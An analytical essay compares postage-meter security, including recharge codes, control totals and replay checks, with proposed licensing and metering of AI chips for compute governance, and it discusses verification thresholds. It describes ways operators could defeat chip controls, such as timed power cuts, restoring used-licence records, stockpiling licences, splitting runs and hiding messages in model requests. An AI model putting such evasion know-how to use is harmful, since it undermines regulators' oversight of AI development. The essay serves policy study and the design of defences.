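The telephone service that Pitney Bowes launched in 1979 sold credit in units of $500. According to *Monitoring and Metering*, each meter contained a tape listing secret recharge codes in order, which the textbook calls a mechanical one-time pad. A customer bought the next code over the phone, and each code worked only once because the tape then advanced to the next one. The codes were only passwords and could not specify an amount, so every top-up had to be the same size.

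The company's engineers had already worked out how to sell variable amounts. *Remote postage meter charging system using an advanced microcomputerized postage meter* (Eckert, Jones and Check, 1978) describes their system, for which they had sought a patent in 1975. The customer calls a data centre on a touch-tone telephone and gives the meter's number, the readings of both registers and the amount wanted. A computer checks the details, and an automated voice reads out a number called a combination. The customer types the amount and the combination into the meter, which calculates its own combination from the amount and adds the credit only if the two match.

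In one version, the data centre and the meter use equivalent formulas to generate the same two secret numbers. Each calculates the combination by multiplying the top-up amount by one number and adding the other. If the secret numbers were 37 and 4,102, the combination for $500 would be 500 × 37 + 4,102, or 22,602. The combination for $600 would be 26,302, so a customer who had paid for $500 could not use that combination to add $600. But anyone who saw both combinations could work out both secret numbers with simple arithmetic, so the numbers have to change after each top-up.

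When Pitney Bowes began selling variable amounts of postage in 1981, it based the codes on the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a US government cipher. It also calculated them partly from the meter's own value counter, so a customer who lied about past use could not recharge the meter. If the counter read 1,200 but the customer reported 1,000, the provider would calculate a code from 1,000, the meter would accept only one based on 1,200, and the top-up would fail.

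If someone had tampered with the counter, an accurate report might not match the provider's sales records, and a false report that did match would produce a useless code. In the system that Eckert and colleagues describe, the data centre asks for the register readings but calculates the code from the meter's identity and the amount, so a false reading would not by itself make the code fail. Even the 1981 codes could not expose someone who printed postage without moving the counter, because the report and the counter would still agree.

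### The two-message download

By 2000, postal devices could exchange messages with the provider's computers. Under USPS's draft criteria, the customer pays USPS directly. The postal security device then creates a request, which the host computer forwards to the provider. The provider checks that the request came from that device and that nobody has altered or replayed it. The provider then sends back a download message containing the credit, and the device must confirm that the message is genuine before changing its balance.

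USPS let each provider propose its own way of authenticating these messages, but it specified how the device should detect a replay. The download message contains the "old control total", which is the sum of the two registers before the top-up. The device compares this total with their current sum. If they are equal, it adds the credit to the descending register. If they differ, it abandons the download and notifies the host.

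The example meter has $1,200 in the ascending register and $50 in the descending register, so its control total is $1,250. The device accepts a $500 top-up message containing the total 1,250, and its control total rises to $1,750. If the operator presents the same message again, the device rejects it because 1,250 no longer matches. Spending the credit doesn't make the message valid again, because printing postage moves value from the descending register to the ascending register without changing their sum.

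| Event | Ascending register | Descending register | Control total | Would the $500 message work now? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Before the top-up | $1,200 | $50 | $1,250 | Yes |
| After the top-up | $1,200 | $550 | $1,750 | No |
| After printing $300 of postage | $1,500 | $250 | $1,750 | No |
| After printing another $250 | $1,750 | $0 | $1,750 | No |

The device needs no list of old messages, because its two registers record how much credit it has received. If a download message goes missing, the provider can resend it without risk of crediting the meter twice. However, customers have to load top-ups one at a time. Two messages prepared while the control total was $1,250 would both contain that figure, and the device would reject whichever arrived second, even if the customer had paid for both.

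The protection would fail if the control total returned to an earlier value, which a refund could cause. Suppose the customer prints $50 of postage after the top-up and claims a refund of the remaining $500. The registers then hold $1,250 and zero, and the old message matches again. The rule that a refund must also make the watchdog timer expire prevents the customer from reusing that message, though USPS may not have had this in mind. Reinitialisation would create a similar problem by returning the total to zero, which the device's first top-up message would match. The new serial number prevents that message from being reused, provided each message is valid for only one serial number.

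The control total also does not protect the watchdog timer, because an audit response restarts the timer without adding money and so leaves the total unchanged. The draft requires the device to authenticate the response and verify its data, but it does not specify how to recognise an old response. Providers, who designed these messages, would have needed a way other than the control total to recognise one.

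### The right device and the right issuer

A chip licence must also work on only one device. Petrie (2024) warns that an attacker could use a single licence on thousands of chips if the chips had no device ID, or one that was easy to change. The risk is more serious than with postage meters because a large data centre has thousands of identical chips in one place.

Postal devices had four-byte serial numbers, and USPS required that each device's keys stay linked to its identity. For a chip without a unique ID, Petrie suggests generating a random number and storing it in secure memory. This number would have to be longer than four bytes. If a million chips each chose a four-byte number at random, about 116 pairs would match, and the two chips in each pair could use the same licences.

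To check that a licence came from the regulator, the chip needs the regulator's public key. Petrie stores it in the firmware, where the chipmaker's signature protects it from changes. O'Gara and colleagues suggest storing the licence provider's key in memory that nobody can modify. If the key is in firmware, the chipmaker can replace it after the matching private key leaks, but anyone who controls the chipmaker's signing key can also put a different regulator in charge. Storing the key in unmodifiable memory prevents that substitution, but it also prevents the chipmaker from replacing the key after a leak.

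A postal device also had to prove its identity to the provider when it asked for credit. In the simplest version of Petrie's scheme, the owner emails the regulator a list of device IDs, which doesn't prove who has the chips. The harm is limited because a licence is useless to an applicant who doesn't have the chip it is for. But a smuggler who did have the chip could lie about where it was and who was using it.

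### A record of used licences

In Petrie's 2024 design, a chip checks each licence against a record of used licences, not a lasting total, and accepts it only if its number is higher than any used before.

O'Gara and colleagues describe a chip that rejects any licence number lower than the one it used most recently. Taken literally, this rule would let an operator reuse the most recent licence indefinitely, because its number is not lower. Petrie's wording avoids this problem. The prepaid electricity meter that stored only the last token number had a similar flaw, since customers could recharge it for ever by alternating between two old tokens.

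The operator must also be unable to restore an earlier version of the record. Standard flash memory is usually easy to write to from outside the chip. Signing the record would stop an operator from forging one, but the operator could still save a genuine copy, use several licences and then put the copy back. A postage meter has the same weakness in principle. If someone restored its registers to $1,200 and $50, it would accept the $500 message again.

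Petrie considers it much safer to use the one-way memory that stores the minimum firmware version. This memory can consist of eFuses, tiny fuses that a chip can blow but cannot repair. Space is limited, however, and he guesses that a chip might have only tens or hundreds of unused bits. O'Gara and colleagues discuss blowing one fuse for each licence, and elsewhere assume that an AI chip stays in use for about three years. To cover three years, licences would need to last an average of about 11 days on a chip with 100 spare fuses, or about 110 days on a chip with ten.

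Petrie proposes solving the shortage by making each licence larger. This weakens the regulator's control, because a chip keeps working until its current licence runs out. The 10²⁵ FLOP training run in the earlier example took about 29 days, so a developer could complete it on one 110-day licence even if the regulator objected on the second day.

The chip needs a new licence after every restart, so restarts would use up the fuses faster. A chip with 100 spare fuses that restarted once a week would use them all in less than two years, even if each licence could have lasted for months.

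If a chip has no suitable memory, Petrie suggests that it could request permission each time it starts. The chip would put random data in each request, and the owner would send the request to the regulator to sign. An old authorisation would not work because it would contain different random data. The postal download also begins with a request from the device, but there the control total makes an old message useless.

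Under this arrangement, the chip cannot resume work after a restart until the regulator replies. If a data centre keeps its chips off outside networks, staff would have to carry the requests out and the replies back in. Petrie suggests signing requests from pre-authorised chips immediately, which would reduce the delay. But the regulator would then need its private key ready for use at all hours, which makes the key harder to protect than if it were kept in a vault.

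The chip also needs a reliable source of random numbers, because an old authorisation would work again if a request ever repeated. USPS required postal devices to contain a random number generator that met the federal security standard. The devices had to test it at initialisation and again when the provider set them up for a customer.

### A balance that survives a power cut

A chip that loses its allowance stops working, which inconveniences the operator but is safe for the regulator. If the chip lost its record of used licences, the operator could reuse old ones. Petrie could therefore keep the allowance in temporary memory and reserve the scarce permanent memory for the licence record.

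Meters had to preserve their balances because postal customers had paid for them in advance. The electronic meter that Eckert and colleagues describe worked from temporary memory, copied its registers to permanent memory when it shut down, and restored them when it started again. According to USPS, by 1995 electronic meters usually held more than one copy of their registers, and a small battery generally powered the memories that held them.

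If a register failed, the provider took the meter to its plant and looked for a surviving copy of the balance. If it found none, it estimated the balance from past top-ups and the customer's own log. The log was optional at the time, and some estimates were based on average daily use. USPS therefore proposed that customers record both registers each day they used the meter, unless the meter kept an equivalent electronic record. If the registers failed, a customer without that record or other valid evidence would get no refund.

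A chip's usage count changes far too quickly to save each new value. Writing to flash memory is relatively slow, and frequent writing wears it out. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the count at intervals, such as once an hour, with a capacitor to power a final save if the electricity fails. An honest operator would then lose little or nothing in a power cut.

They also warn that attackers could time a power cut to interfere with the save. If a chip saved its count once an hour and had no capacitor, an operator could cut the power just before each save and get almost an hour of unrecorded work. One remedy is to round the count up each time the chip starts. This removes the benefit of a well-timed power cut, but it also counts some work that honest operators' chips never did.

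### Proof of past use and the stockpile problem

The 1981 recharge codes gave a meter new credit only if its use had been reported truthfully. The replay check in the 2000 criteria does not require such a report, so USPS relied on device audits, the host's log and the signed envelopes to learn how much postage a meter had printed.

For chips, proof of use matters mainly because it limits stockpiling. Petrie suggests that regulators could require attestation of past use, and he gives this medium importance. Without it, a regulator might issue licences on a fixed schedule, but unused licences would accumulate on any idle chip.

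How well attestation works depends on how many licences the regulator issues at once. Suppose each licence lasts 6.8 days, and the regulator issues four at a time and no more until the chip reports that it has used all four. The chip records a licence as used when it starts running on that licence, so the operator could receive four more with most of the last one unspent. The operator would then hold almost 34 days of work per chip, enough for 10,000 chips to complete the 29-day training run after the regulator had stopped issuing licences. If the regulator issued two at a time, the operator could never hold more than about 20 days of work per chip.

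An expiry date would limit stockpiles more directly, but O'Gara and colleagues note that attackers might slow the chip's clock by changing its surroundings or interfering with its power supply. They suggest that the chip delete its licensing keys if its sensors detect an anomaly. Deletion would be a severe response to an accidental fault, such as a broken cooling fan.

### Protected firmware

In Petrie's 2024 design, firmware carries out all of these checks, so anyone who could replace the firmware could remove them. USPS had to approve every change to a postal device's software and the process for installing it. Providers could insist on an upgrade because they owned the meters. AI chips usually belong to their operators, who would have to install firmware that restricts their own use of the chips. Petrie suggests governments could require this by law, or make it a condition of favourable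 treatment for future chip purchases. Chipmakers could also make it a condition of the warranty.

Secure boot and the one-way version counter are less effective if the chipmaker releases firmware with a security flaw. Suppose version 7 has a flaw that version 8 fixes. A chip whose stored minimum is still 6 will run version 7, because the chipmaker signed it and its number is high enough. The operator could stay on version 7 and exploit the flaw for as long as the chip lasts.

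The chipmaker therefore has to persuade every owner to raise the stored minimum to 8, and the regulator needs evidence that they have done so. Petrie would get this evidence through attestation, but he was unsure whether chips already included the minimum version in their reports. If they didn't, he hoped chipmakers could add it.

### Custody of the issuing keys

Each postal device generated its own private signing key and never released it, so the provider had no copy to lose. The secrets used to issue credit were harder to protect because the provider's computers needed them for every top-up. In 1995, USPS proposed that the duty to report security weaknesses also cover suspected breaches of these computers. As a further safeguard, customers paid USPS directly, so USPS could compare the money it received with the credit the provider's systems issued.

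If a criminal created false postal credit, a single scanned letter could expose it. False credit raises the meter's control total, and every signed envelope carries both register values, so the scan could show that the meter had received more credit than the provider had sold it. A chip that used forged licences would leave no such evidence.

Petrie warns that anyone who obtained the regulator's private key could create licences that looked authentic. He suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, or from a fraction of them such as two-thirds. If any two of three regulators had to sign, a thief would need to steal two keys, and the system could still work while one regulator was unavailable. Requiring all three would make theft even harder, but any one of them could then stop every chip by refusing to sign.

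The choice is harder when there are only two rival states. If one signature is enough, each state can license its own chips without the other's consent, but if both are required, either state can shut down the other's data centres by refusing to sign. A third signatory would help only if both states trusted it. Petrie observes that the choice depends partly on which organisations regulate chips, and O'Gara and colleagues leave the design of multi-party licensing as an open research question.

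Dividing control of the licences achieves little if one company controls the firmware, because a new version could ignore the licence check. Someone might steal the chipmaker's signing key or persuade an employee to add a backdoor. The insider frauds in postage and electricity are a reason to take the risk from employees seriously.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chips could reject any update to the mechanism unless several international parties had approved it. They propose this mainly to protect against a government expanding its surveillance, but it would also make a stolen or misused firmware key less dangerous. But urgent repairs would need the same approval, so a state exploiting a flaw could delay the fix.

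### Why the cryptography must be replaceable

The 2000 postal criteria accepted digital signatures made with DSA, RSA with a 1,024-bit key, or ECDSA, which uses elliptic curves. All three relied on SHA-1, which condenses a message into a short fingerprint for signing. USPS was willing to consider other methods if they were at least as strong, met industry standards and would cost little or nothing extra to support. The data that each device signed included a one-byte code for the algorithm, so a verifier could handle several algorithms at once.

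This flexibility was useful because a cipher can lose its approval. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists devices that have passed testing against the federal security standard. Its entry for a Pitney Bowes product, *Compliant Meter Postal Security Device*, now has historical status because Skipjack, one of the device's ciphers, is no longer approved. The entry also lists DES, the cipher behind the 1981 recharge codes, but not among the approved algorithms.

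A second Pitney Bowes device passed its tests in December 2009. Its NIST entry, *Pitney Bowes iButton Postal Security Device (PSD)* (2009), is now historical too, because the agency changed its requirements for random number generators. Both approvals ended because of the algorithms inside the hardware, not because of a fault in the tamper protection. Neither entry suggests that anyone broke into the device or records how many were still in customers' mailrooms when the approval ended.

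The problem became more pressing in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so more careful programming would not remove them. They do not affect NIST's standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers and relies on different mathematics. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public, but they brought forward their own switch to these standards by several years, to the first half of 2027.

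They did not name the algorithms, so the public cannot tell whether the signatures that protect today's AI chips are affected. Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of national security systems to adopt post-quantum cryptography faster. It warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later, according to *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The agency was also concerned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages, presumably to read them later. That matters less for licences, which are not secret. The danger for a chip regulator is forgery, which would begin as soon as someone learned to exploit a weakness in the signature method.

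An attacker who could work out a regulator's private key from its public key could forge the regulator's signature without stealing the key. Requiring signatures from several regulators would add little protection if they all used the same algorithm, because the attacker could forge every signature in the same way. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that readiness now depends on being able to change algorithms, not on faith in any one of them.

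In Petrie's 2024 design, the chipmaker could change the licence algorithm through a firmware update. The signature check in secure boot is harder to change, because it must run before the firmware and manufacturers usually build it into permanent memory. If that check used a broken algorithm, an attacker could sign false firmware and the chip would accept it. Nvidia's description of the H100, which Petrie quotes, mentions "key revocation", the ability to cancel a compromised key. Cancelling a key helps after a theft, but not if attackers can forge signatures for every key that uses the algorithm.

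The public key wired into the chip in Petrie's 2025 design is safe from software attacks, but nobody can replace it. The design relies mainly on its mixture of security blocks to protect against a mathematical breakthrough.

The short working life of AI chips reduces the problem. If a chip stays in use for about three years, its algorithms have to remain secure for that long after the sale, plus the time the design spends in development and production. Postal systems lasted longer, but USPS could refuse mail from an outdated meter, and the provider could take the meter back. A chip regulator would have neither power over hardware that the operator owned. An operator who wanted to avoid the limits would also have a strong reason to keep any chip whose licences had become easy to forge.

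## What a chip's counter can say about a training run

A postage meter counts money, which is what the postal service wants to protect. Regulators worry about how dangerous a finished AI model will be, which a chip can't measure. The closest measurable quantity is the amount of computation used in training, and most proposed meters track even that indirectly, by counting something such as clock cycles or electricity. Cornish mine owners had a similar complaint about James Watt's engine counter, which recorded the engine's strokes rather than the water it pumped.

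If every counter works correctly and nobody has tampered with it, we can calculate what its readings would tell us about a training run. We can't use that calculation to check whether a real meter's readings are correct.

### The choice of unit

The 10,000 chips in the earlier example each had a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second. If they run at 40 per cent of that peak for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, the total is:

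10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

At 20 per cent of peak, the total halves to about 1.6 × 10²⁵. But at a steady 1.7 GHz, each chip would count about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ cycles in either case, because its clock ticks at the same rate whether its arithmetic circuits are busy or waiting for data.

The uncertainty can be much larger than a factor of two. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) report in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, that utilisation varies from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent with the workload, hardware and software. The cycle count from this cluster would therefore fit any total between about 8 × 10²³ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A verifier with only this count could not tell whether the run had passed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, which it would do at any utilisation above about 13 per cent.

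A cycle count does give a ceiling on operations: even at full speed, the cluster could have performed only 7.8 × 10²⁵, so the verifier could rule out a run above 10²⁶. But under a limit on cycles, an inefficient operator would use up its allowance as fast as an efficient one while getting less done.

The ceiling also depends on the number format, because chips calculate faster with less precise numbers. In a comment on the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov puts the usual gain from switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic at a factor of two on older chips and 4.4 on Nvidia's new Rubin chips. If the chips in the example doubled their speed this way, the ceiling would rise to about 1.6 × 10²⁶ with no change in the cycle count. A limit stated in FLOP is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the number format.

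A chip's energy use tracks its activity more closely than its cycle count does. Baker and colleagues suggest measuring each chip's power draw over time and multiplying it by the chip's energy efficiency, meaning the operations it performs per unit of energy. But efficiency isn't constant. Some of the power goes into arithmetic, some goes into moving data, and some leaks away whatever the chip is doing. Clock speed and temperature also affect efficiency. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, throughput varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day.

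Suppose each chip draws 700 watts at 40 per cent utilisation in the first run and 500 watts at 20 per cent in the second. These figures are invented, but power rarely falls in proportion to work. A verifier who applied the first run's FLOP per joule to the second would estimate 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 40 per cent above the true figure of 1.6 × 10²⁵. That is still far more accurate than an estimate from the cycle count.

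A few standard electricity meters could cover a whole data centre, but the verifier would have to subtract the power used by cooling and other equipment. Measuring every chip separately would avoid this, but it would require altering the servers to fit thousands of small sensors.

Counting operations directly avoids the problem of utilisation, but the count includes repeated operations. During training, a chip can sometimes recompute an intermediate result more quickly than it can fetch it from memory. Engineers therefore distinguish model FLOP, which counts each necessary operation once, from hardware FLOP, which includes the repeats. If the 40 per cent in the example refers to model FLOP and recomputation adds a third, an operation counter would read about 4.1 × 10²⁵ instead of 3.1 × 10²⁵. The count would be correct, but a developer who had saved memory by recomputing results would appear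 to have trained a larger model.

Memory and network traffic are poor measures of how much computation chips have done, since two programs can do the same arithmetic while moving very different amounts of data. They are more useful for identifying what the chips were doing. Training a frontier model requires fast communication between many chips, so heavy traffic among thousands of chips is a clue that they were working on one job.

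| Unit | What it captures | What it misses | Effect of a fall from 40 to 20 per cent utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock cycles | Running time, adjusted for clock speed | How much arithmetic the chip did per cycle | None |
| Energy | Activity across the whole chip | How much of the power went into arithmetic | Falls, probably by less than half |
| Operations | Arithmetic performed | Whether the chip was repeating earlier work | Halves |
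| Memory traffic | Data moved to and from memory | Arithmetic done on each piece of data | Depends on the cause |
| Network traffic | Cooperation between chips | Work done within a chip | Depends on the cause |

### Adding up thousands of chips

USPS never needed to know which letters belonged to the same mailing, because mailers paid postage on each letter. But a compute threshold applies to a whole training run, so somebody has to add up the readings from thousands of chips.

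To calculate the run's total, the verifier subtracts each chip's reading at the start from its reading at the end, then adds up the differences. Each chip must therefore keep a cumulative count, like a postage meter's ascending register, which the simplest firmware design leaves out. The verifier also needs a correct list of chips, because chips in large clusters fail often enough that operators have to swap them during a run. If 500 of the 10,000 chips failed and were replaced halfway through, and the verifier read only those present at the end, the total would be 2.5 per cent too low.

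O'Gara and colleagues discuss two ways to establish which chips could have worked together. In a "fixed set", the manufacturer assembles chips into a pod whose members can communicate quickly only with each other. Under an "adjustable cap", each chip checks the cryptographic identity of any chip that contacts it and connects to only a permitted number of chips. Management software already shows operators how their clusters are arranged, but a regulator may not be able to rely on software that the operator runs. Evidence from a network switch is harder to dismiss, but it covers only the devices plugged into that switch, not the whole cluster.

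An operator can divide a cluster between several jobs, so even a perfect map of the connections between chips would not show how much compute each job used. The verifier would also need a reading from a chip's counter each time the chip moved between jobs.

Developers can also split a run across sites. If the example run used four data centres with 2,500 chips each, every site would report about 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Each would be below the EU threshold, though the whole run would be at three times the threshold. A developer might do this without meaning to evade the threshold. O'Gara and colleagues note that developers are keen to train across separate clusters for ordinary reasons, and each site may belong to a different cloud company that sees only its own share.

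Splitting a run over time has the same effect. A developer might train a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in spring, release it, and spend another 8 × 10²⁴ improving it in autumn. Neither stage passes 10²⁵, but the autumn model took 1.6 × 10²⁵ in total. Nesov thinks OpenAI and Anthropic probably both continue training existing models in this way. The chips' counters don't record which model each stage started from, so the verifier would need the developer's own history of the model. Baker and colleagues suggest testing such a history by re-running randomly chosen segments of training between saved copies of the model, to see whether the results roughly match.

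### Compute accounting

The verification literature uses "compute accounting" in slightly different ways. O'Gara and colleagues use it to mean signed measurements of the computation in a training run. Baker and colleagues use it to mean a comparison in which a verifier measures how much computing took place in a known data centre, then checks that declared uses explain nearly all of it. This is a form of reconciliation, like the feeder-cable check on prepaid electricity. Baker and colleagues account for chips rather than electricity because electricity has many other uses, and tracking it would require a verifier to pry into activities unrelated to AI.

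They describe three ways to do the comparison with sensors outside the chips. The simplest counts chip-hours, the unit in which cloud companies already bill. The example cluster runs for 21.6 million chip-hours. The verifier takes the operations the operator has declared and works out how many chip-hours they should have needed, assuming efficient use:

chip-hours accounted for = declared model operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed utilisation)

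If the operator declares 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the verifier assumes 40 per cent utilisation, the declared run accounts for all 21.6 million chip-hours. If the operator ran at 20 per cent and declares 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same assumption accounts for only 10.8 million. The remaining hours may be honest inefficiency, but at 40 per cent utilisation they would also be enough for a second, undeclared run of 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would itself be over the EU threshold.

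The assumed utilisation therefore matters a great deal. Baker and colleagues say that training commonly reaches around 50 per cent. If a cautious verifier assumed 50 per cent and an honest operator achieved only 40, a fifth of the operator's chip-hours would appear unaccounted for. A verifier who assumed a lower figure would raise fewer false alarms but leave more room to hide work. One suggestion is that the verifier help operators become more efficient, perhaps with compensation, though between rival states this would amount to giving away technology.

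Another approach estimates hardware operations from power readings and limits how many of them an operator can attribute to each declared model operation. The most cautious limit is one. That limit would leave a quarter of the measured operations unexplained for the operator whose recomputation added a third. An agreement could ban recomputation, but Baker and colleagues expect that this would make training substantially less efficient.

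The third approach is to count the hours in which a chip's pattern of power use and data traffic matches a declared job, since each kind of work should produce a characteristic pattern over time. The verifier could learn the expected pattern by running the same job on similar hardware that it trusted. This could be combined with chip-hour accounting, because an operator who found a way to exceed the assumed utilisation might produce an unfamiliar pattern.

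A percentage of error that is tolerable for one data centre would be too high for a country, because it covers many more chips. If a verifier can account for 95 per cent of the work on 10,000 chips, the remainder equals the output of 500 chips, which would take almost five years to complete the example run. On a fleet of a million chips, the same 5 per cent equals the output of 50,000 chips, which could complete the run in 18 days.

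### Training and inference

Chips that train models can also run them for customers, which is called inference. A raw count of cycles or operations does not distinguish the two, so a rule about training needs another way to tell them apart.

O'Gara and colleagues list several clues to frontier training: a large number of chips, steady use near peak speed, and the communication patterns typical of work divided among many chips. Cloud companies might use such data to classify their customers' work. If a rule covers only development, Baker and colleagues think it could be enough to verify how much computing went to development and how much to everything else, without checking every declared use in detail. An operator could also reserve some chips for inference by locking them into fixed sets too small for large-scale training.

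These methods suit training that runs as one long, uniform job, as it used to. Developers now train a model to predict text (pretraining), then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the results. Those attempts are inference, so a verifier reading the meter presumably couldn't distinguish much of this stage from the model answering customers without also seeing the updates to the model that followed.

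Training done after pretraining is too important to leave out of the count. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives data on several Claude models made by Anthropic, where Kaplan is chief science officer. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better on pretraining than its o3 model but scored 137 against o3's 149. The evaluation set-ups differed, so the exact gaps may not mean much, and the figures don't show how much computation the later training took. But a regulator who stopped counting at the end of pretraining would have seen little difference between the three Sonnet models.

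A developer might use one model to write the training data for another. Whether the computation spent writing that data counts toward the second model's total depends on how the total is defined, and two honest developers could define it differently.

### What a correct total would show

Kaplan's December 2026 article gives reason to doubt how much a verifier would learn even if it solved all of these problems and obtained the right number for every run. He wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in capabilities. According to backslashN, Anthropic has clarified that the totals include reinforcement learning.

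A perfect meter set to raise an alarm at 10²⁶, the threshold in the revoked US executive order, would therefore have missed most of a leading developer's models. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, drew the same conclusion. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June, and that McCandlish wants rules to depend also on a model's actual capabilities and the speed of AI-assisted research. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. If the company is right, two developers could use equal amounts of compute to train quite different models.

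Lowering the threshold helps only for a while. If better methods made training three times as efficient, a developer could match the example model with about 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP, barely above the new threshold. A little more progress would bring the training run below it.

backslashN called the disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on verifying compute. Another commenter in the discussion thought it meant that a secret project would be easier, so a pause in AI development could not last as long. Nesov was less sure. "Most" models leaves room for the strongest ones to have used more, and what matters is the compute needed for the dangerous capabilities in particular. He guessed that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that with the newest methods an equally capable model would still need about 10²⁶. These are an outsider's guesses, but the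 distinction is a good one: a threshold can miss many capable models and still catch the few that a treaty is most concerned with.

Baker and colleagues anticipated the general problem in 2025. They did not expect any agreement to keep a fixed level of capability out of reach indefinitely. Verification would instead cover the most advanced systems, so governments could understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

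The best reply in defense of metering is that algorithmic improvements often depend on compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his made-up example, one technique improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. Someone who stole the technique but had few chips would get little from it.

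Finding better algorithms also takes compute, because researchers have to test their ideas. METR, an independent evaluator, attributed 80 per cent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the share falls below half after accounting for the growth in computing for experiments. In his model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so halving research compute while labour stays the same would slow progress by about 27 per cent. The exponents are assumptions, though he says his main conclusion doesn't depend on them.

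Anthropic's spending also suggests that the runs which produce released models are a small part of what its chips do. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of the research group Epoch AI puts the company's bill for compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At $2 per chip-hour, a price that Baker and colleagues use for Nvidia's H100, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on the example chips would cost about $140 million, so one quarter's spending would pay for roughly 70 such runs. The comparison is rough, since much of the money presumably goes on serving customers. A meter on every chip would also count the work outside those runs, which a threshold for single runs leaves out.

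A limit on research compute would need a new definition of what to count. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose one for laws or voluntary commitments. They want a definition that companies can't escape by relabelling their work, and they would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. The simplest version would count everything an AI company does, and a chip meter could support that without anyone having to classify the work. They prefer to exempt some work, such as safety research, so that a company could still use its remaining compute for it. The exemption would require evidence of the work's purpose, which a count of operations doesn't provide.

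Anthropic has offered the public some of that evidence. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures, one of which is how compute is allocated, and the company plans to let outside evaluators monitor it from within. Chip meters could check whether the compute reported in each category adds up to the right total, but not whether each job is in the right category.

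The allocation could also change quickly. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out that if a limit moved compute away from capabilities research, a company could move it back once the limit ended, and progress would jump. The chips would be just as busy before and after the move, so their combined count might hardly change.

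## Which postal assumptions fail for AI developers, and the proposed remedies

Mailers with postage meters already run the machines that charge them, including large mailers that could save millions of dollars with a false count. An AI developer running the meter that limits it would have a similar incentive to cheat, so if the postal comparison fails, it must fail for some other reason.

Postage metering works because arrangements outside the meter limit what a mailer can gain by cheating. Letters have to go through the postal service, a meter that stops working prints no postage, and the mailer does not own the meter. Independent records can reveal a false count, the postal service can absorb small losses, and one country's law binds everyone involved. An AI developer may lack any of these conditions, and researchers have proposed substitutes for all of them.

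### Letters pass through the sorting office

The German post office once sold postage as a computer file under a scheme called Stampit. The file contacted the post office when a customer printed it, so nobody could print the same stamp twice. Customers lost their money if the paper jammed, so they learned to copy the stamp first. Britain learned from this, according to *Monitoring and Metering*. When a customer's computer reports printing a stamp, the British system only marks the stamp as doubtful. It cancels the stamp when it appears at a sorting office. Customers can print any number of copies, because a copy is worthless until the postal service handles the envelope.

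A trained AI model is a file that its developer can run on the chips that trained it, and no regulator has to handle it first. Baker and colleagues point out that a secret model might go unnoticed for some time if its owner used it only internally, for example to speed up AI research. Even a released model, unlike a metered envelope, does not carry a signed meter reading.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes putting a network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable, on every link between the data centre and the outside world. The tap would record hashes of the traffic, which are short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the data but do not reveal its contents. The hashes and the original data would later go into a secure computer cluster, which could check whether they matched each other and what the operator had declared.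 The verifier would trust this cluster but would not see the data inside it.

The operator could send out undeclared work over any link without a tap. By the proposal's own account, people could also hide messages in ordinary requests to an AI model, because users can type whatever they like. A tap at the edge would also miss a model that a developer trains and uses in the same building, or that somebody carries out on a storage drive.

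More taps on the internal network would help with work that never leaves it. But Baker and colleagues say that tapping all the traffic between chips would require changes to advanced, proprietary networking hardware, some of which comes in the same package as the AI chip. The taps would also reveal little about encrypted traffic unless the operator shared the keys.

### A dead meter prints nothing

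A mailer who breaks a postage meter can't send letters, but a chip whose usage counter fails may go on computing. Petrie's off-switch design deals with this by making the chip's results useless when its security blocks stop. Other designs rely more on keeping the operator away from the counter, which is difficult because physical access to a chip weakens the protections on today's AI chips.

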